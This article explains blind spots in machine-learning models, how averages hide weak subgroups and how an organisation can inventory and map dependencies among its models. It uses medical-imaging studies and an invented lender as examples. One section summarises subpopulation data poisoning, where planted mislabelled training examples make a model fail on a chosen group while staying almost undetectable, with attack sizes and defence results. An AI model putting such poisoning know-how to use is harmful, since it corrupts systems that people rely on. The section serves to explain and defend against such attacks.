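# Blind spots in connected machine-learning models: finding them, tracing their effects and guarding against them

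## What a blind spot is and how an organisation's models are connected

A blind spot is a recognisable kind of input on which a model does much worse than its average, and which the model's owner has not identified. For example, a speech recogniser might transcribe most callers well but garble those with a particular regional accent, and the company running it might never find out. When an organisation runs several models, a blind spot in one can affect others, because one model's output is often another's input. Models with the same training data or supplier also tend to go wrong on the same cases. People who build, buy or review models therefore have to find each model's blind spots and work out where else in the organisation they matter.

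### Models, test sets and averages

Developers choose a model's general form, which has many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure tunes these numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. Each of their 223,228 images had a label giving the answer, and they used 178,684 of the images as training data.

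They tested the model on different images. Kästner (2025) explains in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around models, that a model with enough freedom can memorise its training examples like a lookup table. A perfect score on those examples would not show how well it handles new ones, so developers hold some examples back. Bissoto and colleagues kept 22,263 images for adjustments during development and another 22,281 to test the finished model. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, defining testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*).

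The model's accuracy on the test set, the share of images it classified correctly, was 0.87. Accuracy is an aggregate metric, one number averaged over all test inputs. The model's sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it caught, was 0.47, so it missed more than half of them despite an accuracy of 0.87. Its specificity, the share of unaffected images it cleared, was 0.94. All these metrics describe the test set as a whole, and they carry over to real use only as far as the test set resembles the inputs that arrive later.

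### Slices and blind spots

To learn more than a model's average score, a tester splits the test set into slices. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property. *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post, lists subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. For example, X-rays taken from the side form one slice, and X-rays of patients over 60 form another. The images that belong to both also form a slice.

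Bissoto and colleagues first sliced their test set by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They then used an algorithm to group the images by similarity, based on the model's predictions and features from a second, general-purpose image model. Accuracy across the resulting 15 groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In the worst group, the model classified almost every heart as enlarged (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02), so its accuracy roughly equalled the share of patients who had the condition. The dataset has more than 80 annotated attributes, but the conventional slices did not reveal accuracy this low. Researchers use the term hidden stratification when a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which performance may differ.

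For the blind spot itself there is a formal definition. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, take a classifier *f*, a labelled dataset *D* and a performance metric *p*. A subset Ψ of *D* is a blind spot if a human-understandable concept unites its members and if

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

which means that the model performs far worse inside the subset than on everything outside it. The formula sets no figure for "far worse", so a reviewer has to choose a threshold to suit the use.

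The uniting concept matters because anyone can assemble a subset with very low accuracy by collecting the model's mistakes. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search tool that returned only the other 10% would make the model's accuracy on all such images look like zero. By this standard the worst group of X-rays is a doubtful case, since its most distinctive property was the model's own high scores, which describe the failure rather than the patients. A second weak group, with accuracy 0.76, is a better candidate. One of its defining features was pacemakers, which a clinician could act on, although only 200 test images carried any annotation about them.

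When practitioners call an error a "blind spot", they usually also mean that the model's owner does not know about it. *ESCAPE* (2023), a paper on visual tools for finding such errors, also calls them "unknown unknowns". The formal definition does not require the owner to be unaware, but whether the owner knows makes a large practical difference in an organisation.

### Random error, drift and known limitations

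Whether one steel axle breaks is largely independent of whether the next one does, so a railway can calculate how much safety a spare axle adds. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, warns against applying this reasoning to models, because most trained models are deterministic and repeat the same mistake whenever they receive the same input. The chapter's example is a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If its mistakes were random, the risk would be spread thinly across everyone. Instead, the risk is concentrated on wheelchair users, and a second copy of the detector would miss them too.

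As a rough test, errors belong to a blind spot if a description of the input, written before anyone looks at the output, would let a person predict that the model is more likely to fail. Scattered errors can't be predicted this way. But a slice with a dozen examples can score badly by chance, so Kästner advises collecting more data for a small slice that matters before trusting its score.

A blind spot often comes from a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert to treat the condition. These models often missed collapsed lungs in images without a drain. These images are likely to include those of untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

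Drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs *X* and correct answers *y*, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) writes as p_t(X, y) for time *t*. Virtual drift is a change in p(X) alone, meaning that the mix of inputs has shifted, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. Real drift is a change in p(y|X), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer, as when radiologists adopt a stricter criterion for an enlarged heart. A monitoring team can detect virtual drift without labels, but detecting real drift typically requires them.

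A blind spot can be present on the day a model goes into service and stay equally bad for years without anything changing. If the mix of inputs then shifts towards a slice that the model handles badly, its average performance falls, even though it treats each input just as it did before. A team that looks only for what has changed may miss that the weakness is old.

A known limitation and a blind spot can have the same error rate and differ only in whether people know about them. If a hospital knows that a diagnostic model does poorly on young patients, it can keep the model out of the children's ward. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must document such limitations. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, their instructions for use must state the expected level of accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, "when appropriate",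 the system's performance on specific groups of people.

A weakness stops being a blind spot once the model's owner has found and recorded it, but it can become one again for a colleague who builds a second model on top of the first and never receives the record. This is rare when one team runs a single model but common in a portfolio, which is all the models an organisation uses, including those it buys.

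### Three kinds of connection

Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, collected 2,928 open-source projects and examined 26 end-user applications closely. Of the 26, 23 contained more than one model, and half contained more than five. Many of those models were alternatives for the same task, with the user or the program choosing one, and several applications held models for unrelated tasks. In seven applications, one model's output went into another. These are public projects, many of them prototypes, so the proportions are weak evidence about banks or hospitals, but the same patterns are easy to recognise elsewhere.

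*One model's output feeds another.* In one household robot in the sample, one model turns sensor readings into a list of obstacles, and a second model uses the list to steer. The obstacle detector is the upstream model and the navigator is the downstream one. If the detector misses a glass table, the navigator plans a route through it, and may do so without making any error of its own. Chains can be longer and can merge. A video-description program in the same sample has six models. Some process the pictures, one processes the sound, and a language model combines the results into a single text.

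*Models share training data, a base model or a supplier.* Sens and colleagues found that 41% of the projects load pre-trained models, which other people have trained and which can serve as the base for a new model, and that 58% contain model code copied from other projects. Suppose that a phone's photo album and a farmer's field camera were both built from the same image model, which learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. Both products will then have trouble recognising a cow on a beach. An engineer who traces only the flow of data will find no link between the products, because no data pass between them. *Planning for Mistakes* argues more generally that models with the same training data tend to make similar mistakes because they rely on the same spurious correlations.

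Bank supervisors have addressed both of these connections. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model as sound practice. Under the guidance, aggregate risk includes dependencies among models and reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. The guidance also acknowledges that vendors may not disclose the code, data and methodology behind the models they sell. A bank can hardly check whether two products share training data if neither vendor will describe them. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to read documents must decide for itself how to govern that step.

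*Several models judge the same person or case.* A job seeker may apply to several firms that each use a model to screen applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that used models to decide which applicants to recommend to 156 employers, based on how the applicants played a set of online games. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for further applications within 330 days. Forty-two of its models screened for more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected at any other company that used it.

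In that case the models share a supplier as well as an applicant, but these are separate connections. A person may apply for a mortgage and for life insurance in the same week and be assessed by two models from unrelated vendors, with different tasks and different forms to fill in. The models are still connected through the person who bears the results. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure of how often one individual gets a bad outcome from every model, and it explicitly allows for different tasks and inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) records such outcomes in a failure matrix, a table with a row for each individual and a column for each decision-maker. The full table shows which people every model gets wrong, but a model's owner, looking at one column, sees each of these cases as an ordinary error among many.

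### An invented lender

A fictional small lender can illustrate most of this. All its figures are invented, and they are round to keep the calculations simple. They are not estimates of how real lenders perform.

The lender handles 100,000 loan applications a year and runs four models. Each applicant uploads a payslip, and a document reader extracts the income from it. An income model uses this figure to estimate what the applicant can afford, and a risk model approves or declines the loan based on that estimate. A fraud model also uses the reader's output to look for signs of deception.

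About 5,000 of the applicants (5%) have irregular payslips, perhaps because their hours change from week to week or they work for several employers. Accuracy here is the share of payslips from which the reader extracts the right income.

| Applicants | Applications a year | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary payslips | 95,000 | 98.5% |
| With irregular payslips | 5,000 | 68.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 97% |

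The lender's staff have seen only the bottom row. Their database has no field that marks a payslip as irregular, so nobody has calculated the other two rows. The irregular payslips are a blind spot because a person can describe them, the reader does far worse on them than on the rest, and its owner doesn't know this. The reader was already this weak on them the day the lender switched it on, so drift did not cause the problem.

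The reader is upstream of both the income model and the fraud model, and the income model is upstream of the risk model. The risk and fraud models assess the same applicant for different purposes, and both depend on the reader's output from the same payslip. If the reader understates an applicant's pay by a few pounds, the lender's answer will probably be the same, but if it misses a second job, the answer may change. Following the payslip from one model to the next does not show whether the four models share a supplier or training records, so somebody has to ask.

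## How a good average can conceal a serious failure

The lender's document reader gets 97% of payslips right overall and only 68.5% of the irregular ones. Both figures hold at once because an aggregate metric weights each slice by its size. Suppose a tester divides the test set into slices that don't overlap and that together cover every input. If slice *k* holds a share p_k of the inputs, and the model's accuracy on it is a_k, then aggregate accuracy is

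A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … = Σ p_k a_k.

For the reader, this is 0.95 × 98.5% + 0.05 × 68.5% = 97%.

A slice with share *p* contributes at most *p* to the sum, so the aggregate falls by no more than *p* even if the model comes to fail on every input in the slice. If the reader got every irregular payslip wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 3.4 points, to 93.6%.

The errors are concentrated in a small group of applicants, which the average does not show. The reader misreads 1,425 of the 95,000 ordinary payslips and 1,575 of the 5,000 irregular ones, so more than half of its 3,000 errors affect just 5% of applicants. An applicant with an irregular payslip is 21 times as likely as anyone else to have their income misread.

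Overall accuracy also depends on who applies. If the lender starts advertising to people with several jobs, and irregular payslips grow from 5% to 20% of the total, accuracy drops to 0.80 × 98.5% + 0.20 × 68.5% = 92.5%. Errors per 100,000 applications rise from 3,000 to 7,500, although the reader has not changed.

The same weights can mislead a buyer comparing two products. Suppose a vendor offers a new reader that scores 99% on ordinary payslips and 63.5% on irregular ones. Its aggregate accuracy is 97.2%, so it looks slightly better than the old one, but it makes 250 more errors a year on the applicants the old reader already served worst. With these shares, a one-point gain on ordinary payslips cancels a 19-point loss on irregular ones, because the average weights each type of payslip by how common it is, regardless of how much a mistake harms the applicant.

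### Collapsed lungs and hip fractures

In medicine, rare cases are often the dangerous ones. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named hidden stratification and measured it in several collections of X-rays.

One of their models was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the weakness mentioned earlier. The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, so that the team could score the model on each group separately.

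The models were scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model gives each image a number, and a hospital chooses a cut-off above which the number counts as a diagnosis. As the cut-off moves, the curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

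For collapsed lungs the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The model was therefore weakest on the group that includes the untreated patients. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which kept the overall figure high. (If all three figures used the same healthy images for comparison, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The published 0.87 is lower, so the comparisons probably differ in some way, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large enough to survive that.)

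The hip-fracture model was much stronger, with an overall AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 across 643 fractures, but only 0.900 on the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. It was 0.911 on 81 fractures of the femoral neck (labelled "cervical"). The subtle fractures were 6% of the total but accounted for about four of the model's roughly 12 misses. If the model had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity could still have been 0.94. Four misses are few, and small samples give less precise estimates, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the difference from the overall figure statistically significant.

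### Why some subgroups do badly

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that a subgroup can be vulnerable if it is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing features are subtle, or the model relies on a spurious correlation that does not hold in that subgroup.

Rarity matters because training usually minimises average error over the training examples. A slice with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the weight in that average, so getting it right reduces the average only slightly. But a model can still do well on a rare slice. In a third collection, of bones and joints, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases. The model detected these with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 overall, presumably because metal implants are easy to see.

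Degenerative joint disease was the weak subgroup in that collection, with an AUC of 0.76, even though it was present in 43% of the abnormal cases. Poor labels were partly responsible. Of the images in which a reviewing radiologist saw the disease, only 60% were originally labelled abnormal, so the model was often trained on the wrong answer. Poor labels can also corrupt the test, since a model that repeats the labellers' mistake is marked correct. The visual signs of the disease are also subtle, and the experiment does not separate the effect of subtlety from that of poor labels. Rarity and subtlety were similarly mixed in the hip-fracture data. The four causes are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of how much each contributed to the failures.

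The chest drain is the clearest example of a spurious correlation, because a model that has learned to detect drains is less likely to learn what an untreated lung looks like.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the joint-disease result unlikely to matter clinically, because the condition is rarely a surprise or an emergency. A large gap can do less harm than a small one, so a reviewer needs someone who knows the work to judge which gaps are serious.

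More recent medical studies report the same problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the main reasons that systems fail in practice and recommends that developers publish subgroup sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality after accounting for breast density, race and age. Breast density had no significant effect on misses but did affect false alarms, so a subgroup can look safe on one metric and poor on another.

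### Accuracy on the line

A buyer who accepts that averages hide weak slices might still choose the model with the best average, reasoning that a better model tends to be better everywhere. There is good evidence for a version of this idea. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested each one on data from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) and on data from a different source (out-of-distribution). In one test, the in-distribution data were satellite photographs taken between 2002 and 2013, and the out-of-distribution data were photographs from 2016 to 2018.

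Miller and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on new data on the other. After they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in rescaled new-data accuracy among 162 models of satellite images, and 99.5% among 1,060 models tested on a re-collected set of small photographs. Models often lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. The satellite result is especially favourable to the theory because they scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst.

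They also reported exceptions. On slides of breast-cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same slides to retrain the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every case, longer training raised accuracy at familiar hospitals but lowered it at the new one. This trade-off was no longer visible when they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all the networks on one chart. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, and argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

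A spurious correlation can raise a model's accuracy on familiar data while lowering it on unfamiliar data. The more a model relies on grass to recognise cows, the higher it scores on cows in fields and the lower on cows on beaches. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to remove or reverse the usual pattern, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data.

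For *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a majority and a minority group, then tested them on an equal mix of the two. If the training split is 90% to 10%, accuracy on familiar data is a weighted average, 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy, while accuracy on the equal mix gives each group a weight of 0.5. Plotted against each other, the two groups' accuracies formed a curve, which bent more when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation. Along part of the curve, where the vendor's new payslip reader would be, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

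### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the line holds for parts of the new data as well as for the whole. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each new example. The researchers train up to 4,200 models on the familiar data, run them all on the new examples, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then search for a subset **s** of a fixed size *S* that solves

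min corr(acc_familiar, acc_new(**s**)),

where the correlation runs across models. In other words, they look for the *S* examples on which being good at the familiar data goes with being bad at the new data. There are far too many subsets to try one by one, so they give every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights in small steps, with a penalty that holds the total near *S*. They use 60% of the models to make the selection and 20% to tune it, and report the correlation on the remaining 20%.

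The table gives the largest subsets for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so it is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| New data | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset (share) | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
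| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Cancer slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Cancer slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 6% figure is for the sketches, and the 75% figure, which the paper also reports, is for the chest X-rays.

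The table supports a weaker claim than the quotation. A correlation of −0.3 is a mild tendency across hundreds of models, so a model could still be strong on both kinds of data. For the sketches and one of the hospitals, the rank correlation is positive, so models that ranked higher on familiar data also tended to rank higher on the selected examples. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the sketch subset may be too small and noisy to be informative. The quotation is closest to literally true for a smaller set of 30,000 chest X-rays, 42% of the total, on which both correlations were −0.99, an almost complete reversal of the models' order.

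### Whether selecting for failure exaggerates it

Leaving out some of the test images can make the better of two models look worse. Suppose that, on 1,000 X-rays, model A is right on 900 and model B on 800. Both are right on 750, both are wrong on 50, only A is right on 150, and only B is right on 50. If the 150 that only A gets right are discarded, B is right on 800 of the remaining 850 and A on 750. Someone could then report that A is "worse on 85% of the images". But the two models do equally well on 800 of those 850 images, and A does worse only on the other 50, which were kept because A got them wrong.

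OODSelect is open to a similar objection. An example that every model gets right raises all their scores on the subset by the same amount, so it barely changes the correlation but still counts towards the subset's size. The percentages in the table can therefore include many examples that don't contribute to the reversal.

Some of the paper's checks show that the method finds more than noise. The reported correlations come from models that were not used to select the examples, so the selected examples reflect something that models trained on the same data share. The pattern weakened but remained when the selecting and testing models came from different design families. Random subsets of any substantial size kept the positive correlation, so chance does not explain the result. Difficulty does not explain it either, because the examples that models most often got wrong generally gave a correlation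 near zero until the subsets became large. The reversal also seems to depend on the training data. General-purpose models of images and text, which the researchers had not trained on the familiar data, showed positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, since those models may have already seen the public datasets.

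The checks don't establish whether *new* examples of the same kind would show the reversal, because the final test uses new models on the old examples. Finding out would require a description of what the examples in a subset have in common, and the current descriptions barely distinguish the subsets from the rest of the data. In the large chest X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of all the new X-rays. A radiologist could not use a difference that small to predict which patients a model will fail. Most of these subsets don't yet meet the definition of a blind spot in the previous section.

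The selected percentages are a poor estimate of how many patients a hospital's model will fail, but they are good evidence that a strong correlation across a whole dataset can coexist with a strong reversal in a large part of it. A model that is better on average is therefore not necessarily better for everyone. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of aggregation, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's "often".

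Accuracy on the line remains useful to a buyer who cares about overall performance on a new mix of cases. If the lender opens a branch in another city and knows nothing else about two readers, it should probably choose the one with the higher score, but it should not assume that this reader will also be better for applicants with irregular payslips.

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled payslips is not a safe substitute for labelling them. Liang and colleagues found that methods which estimate accuracy from how often different models agree systematically overestimate performance when there are spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on new data, also found that current methods fail on subgroups defined by strong spurious correlations, but work considerably better on subgroups without them. The estimates are therefore least reliable where a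 hidden failure is most likely.

### Blind spots that an attacker creates

An attacker can also create a blind spot deliberately by planting false examples in the training data. Developers often gather this data from sources they don't control, such as public websites or users' devices. In a subpopulation poisoning attack, the false examples concern one recognisable group. They might, for instance, resemble the group's records but carry the wrong label. The model learns the wrong answer for that group and behaves almost normally for everyone else. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places this between attacks that lower overall accuracy and attacks on a few specific inputs. The attacker doesn't need to alter the inputs the model receives later, because ordinary inputs from the group trigger the failure.

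Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured two effects: the rise in the error rate inside the target group, which they call target damage, and the rise outside it, which they call collateral damage. If the group's share is *p*, the weighted-average formula gives

fall in aggregate accuracy = p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

In one experiment, researchers attacked an image classifier that was 86.3% accurate, targeting one small group of images at a time. For each group, they added about as many false examples to the training data as the group had members in the attacker's own data. In the five groups that suffered most, the error rate rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points outside the target group. Because each group made up only about 0.7% of the images, overall accuracy would have fallen by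 about 1.7 points, which a developer could easily attribute to an unlucky training run.

Results for other models varied. In a model that classified faces by gender, adding an average of 38 false examples to 7,000 genuine ones raised the error rate by 38.5 points in the five worst-hit groups and by 2.9 points elsewhere. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the increases were 12.9 and 0.5 points. A model that used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 was 91.4% accurate on Black women whose education ended with high school. Its accuracy on this group fell to 76.7% after an attack with twice as many false records as the group had members.

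These averages cover the groups that the attack damaged most, so they show what an attacker can achieve by choosing a target well and are a weaker guide to the effect on a typical group. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that groups in the census data differ widely in vulnerability, even to stronger attacks. The attacker in these experiments also had advantages, including separate data similar to the developer's and the computing power to train a comparable model.

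Existing defences gave uneven protection. One, TRIM, repeatedly removes the training examples that the model fits worst. When Jagielski and colleagues tried it on the face data under their heaviest attack, it eliminated a 48-point rise in errors for one group but increased another group's rise from 24 points to 26. They also prove that, for models that make decisions group by group, no purely automatic defence can rule out these attacks. The proof doesn't cover defences that draw on human knowledge, and they suggest one such defence, which is to check the finished model on a varied, carefully annotated set of examples. Whoever assembles the set has to know which groups might be targets. The lender may never see the data used to train a payslip reader it buys, but it can still collect irregular payslips, record the correct incomes and test the reader on them.

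## Listing the models and drawing their connections

The lender has to decide which of its four models to test first. When the staff list the models and draw what feeds what, they see that the other three all depend on the document reader. That is a reason to test the document reader first, even though the risk model is the one used to turn people down.

### The inventory

The work starts with finding every model in use, including those that staff don't think of as models. A bank may have thousands, according to UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, an article from the British banking trade body, and some are inside bought products such as fraud-prevention software. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the model-risk rules of Canada's federal financial regulator, an institution should periodically survey its departments to find new models. Respondents forget things and may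 not know that a product contains a model, so it helps to check their answers against supplier invoices and logs of which programs call outside services.

Someone then records each model's owner, purpose, inputs, outputs, training data, base model and supplier. The recorded purpose should be what the model is actually used for. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to compare each model's intended use with its actual use and to record its limitations (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). If the list is shared, other teams that build on the model can see these limitations.

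Suppose the lender bought its reader and its fraud model from different vendors and built the other two itself. Its first inventory, without the owners' names, might look like this.

| Model | Input | Output | Output goes to | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Payslip | Applicant's income | Income model, fraud model | Bought; training data and base model unknown |
| Income model | Reader's income figure | What the applicant can afford | Risk model | Built from past applications |
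| Risk model | Income model's estimate | Approval or refusal | Applicant | Built from past loans |
| Fraud model | Reader's output | Warning of possible deception | Fraud staff | Bought; training data and base model unknown |

It is better to write "unknown" than to leave a cell blank, because a blank could also mean that there is nothing to report.

It is also safer to find out who uses a model's output before rating its risk. Under E-23, an institution keeps six basic facts about every model it identifies, but it has to record dependencies and data sources only for models whose risk it considers more than negligible. Someone who looked at the reader in isolation might well call its risk negligible, since it only copies a number from a payslip, and then nobody would have to record the connections that show otherwise.

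### The dependency graph

The fourth column of the table is enough to draw the lender's dependency graph. It has four points and three arrows: reader to income model, income model to risk model, and reader to fraud model. No arrow runs directly from the reader to the risk model, and the people who run the risk model may never have heard of the reader, but their model depends on it through the income model. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants a firm-wide inventory to help identify both direct and indirect dependencies.

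Shared sources need a different kind of line, because no output passes along them. The staff can add a point for each data set, base model and supplier, and join it with a dashed line to every model that uses it. The lender's income and risk models both come from its own past records. If those records contain incomes that the reader extracted, its old mistakes are in the training data of both. The two bought products may also share a base model. If a vendor won't say, the dashed line gets a question mark. (How much a shared source raises the chance of a shared failure is something the lender would have to measure.)

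The graph should also show feedback loops, where a model's output later affects the model itself. The lender's risk model has one because the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the next version of the model will train on applicants whom the present version approved. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this a direct feedback loop in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and suggest weakening it by adding some randomness or by keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. For example, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses.

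Other loops run through the outside world and are harder to draw. In one of the paper's examples, one system chooses which products a web page shows and another chooses the reviews beside them. Neither system takes the other's output as input, but improving either one changes what visitors click on, which changes how the other behaves.

### Why the reader comes first

The simplest way to rank the models is to count how many others each one can reach by following the arrows. The reader reaches three, the income model reaches one, and the risk and fraud models reach none. The count is crude because it gives the risk model a zero even though people are refused loans based on its output, and because it treats an input that a downstream model barely uses the same as one that determines the output.

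A better method is to write beside each model the final decisions its output can affect. The income model affects loan decisions, as the risk model does, so it should matter about as much to the lender. The reader makes no decision itself, but it is the only one of the four that can affect every decision the lender's models make, both loan decisions and fraud warnings.

There are two further reasons to test the reader most closely. The income and fraud models both work from the reader's output, not the payslip itself, so they are unlikely to detect a misreading. The reader is also comparatively easy to test, because a member of staff can check its output against the income printed on the payslip in a minute or two. The risk model is much harder to test, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

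Assessors can miss this if they apply formal rating schemes mechanically. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to sort models into tiers by complexity and materiality. Materiality covers the size of the business a model affects and the model's importance to decisions. An assessor who counts only the decisions a model makes itself would put the reader near the bottom. The British text doesn't rule out counting decisions further along the arrows, but it doesn't list the number of dependent models as a factor.

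### How maps go wrong

The lender's graph shows only the connections that somebody declared. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that take a model's output as input without its owner's knowledge. Suppose that the lender's marketing team finds a column of incomes in the customer database and builds a model on it to decide who gets a credit-card offer. The team has no reason to think that the incomes come from the reader. The engineers who run the reader don't know about the new model, so when they change the reader, they will test only the income and fraud models.

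This happens without bad intent. Sculley and colleagues write that "engineers will naturally use the most convenient signal at hand", especially when short of time. A related shortcut is the correction cascade, in which a team with a slightly different task trains a second model to adjust the first one's output, and later perhaps a third to adjust the second's.

The paper's main remedy is to control access, so that a system has to identify itself before it can get a model's output. The access list then also shows which systems use each model's output. Sculley and colleagues also describe a tool that lets engineers annotate data sources and inputs, so that automated checks can trace the full tree of dependencies.

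Access control works less well on outputs already in a file or log, because anyone who can open it can use them, possibly years later and after several changes to the model. It helps to store the model's name and version, and the date, next to each output. If the marketing team's column had been labelled "income, from document reader version 2", the team would at least have known whom to ask.

Retiring a model can cause trouble for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a company moves to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a second input to a model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model, which still relied on them for some products, starts making errors. Under E-23, a bank that retires a model should watch for downstream effects.

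Even a complete map goes out of date when a supplier changes a product without announcing it. Even an improvement can cause errors. If an upstream model's output has always been slightly too high, the model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, and an unannounced correction will make that model less accurate. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen version of the upstream output until someone has checked the new one. However, the frozen version may become stale, and keeping several versions costs money.

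A customer can freeze a vendor's model only if the vendor allows it. Otherwise the lender can keep a few hundred payslips aside and run the same ones through the reader every week. If the answers change, the reader has probably changed. (A language model may give slightly different answers from one run to the next, so the lender would look for a larger shift than usual.)

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience at Google and did not count how often these problems occurred. The problems persist, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists undeclared consumers and correction cascades among the recognised kinds of technical debt, the engineers' name for shortcuts that create more work later. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the metaphor, because a debt can be paid off, and argues that these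 dependencies are inherent in applied machine learning. If that is right, an organisation needs someone to own the map of its models and keep it current.

### How complete inventories are

Recent figures come mostly from companies that sell software for tracking AI use, and they suggest that many organisations have not finished listing their models. Larridin's *New study shows C-suite leaders highly confident in AI ROI* surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and found that 62% lacked a complete inventory of the AI applications in use. In CultureAI's *The state of enterprise AI usage control*, a late-2025 survey of 300 security, technology and risk leaders, 72% said they could see how their organisation used AI, and 65% said they still found unapproved AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% said both.

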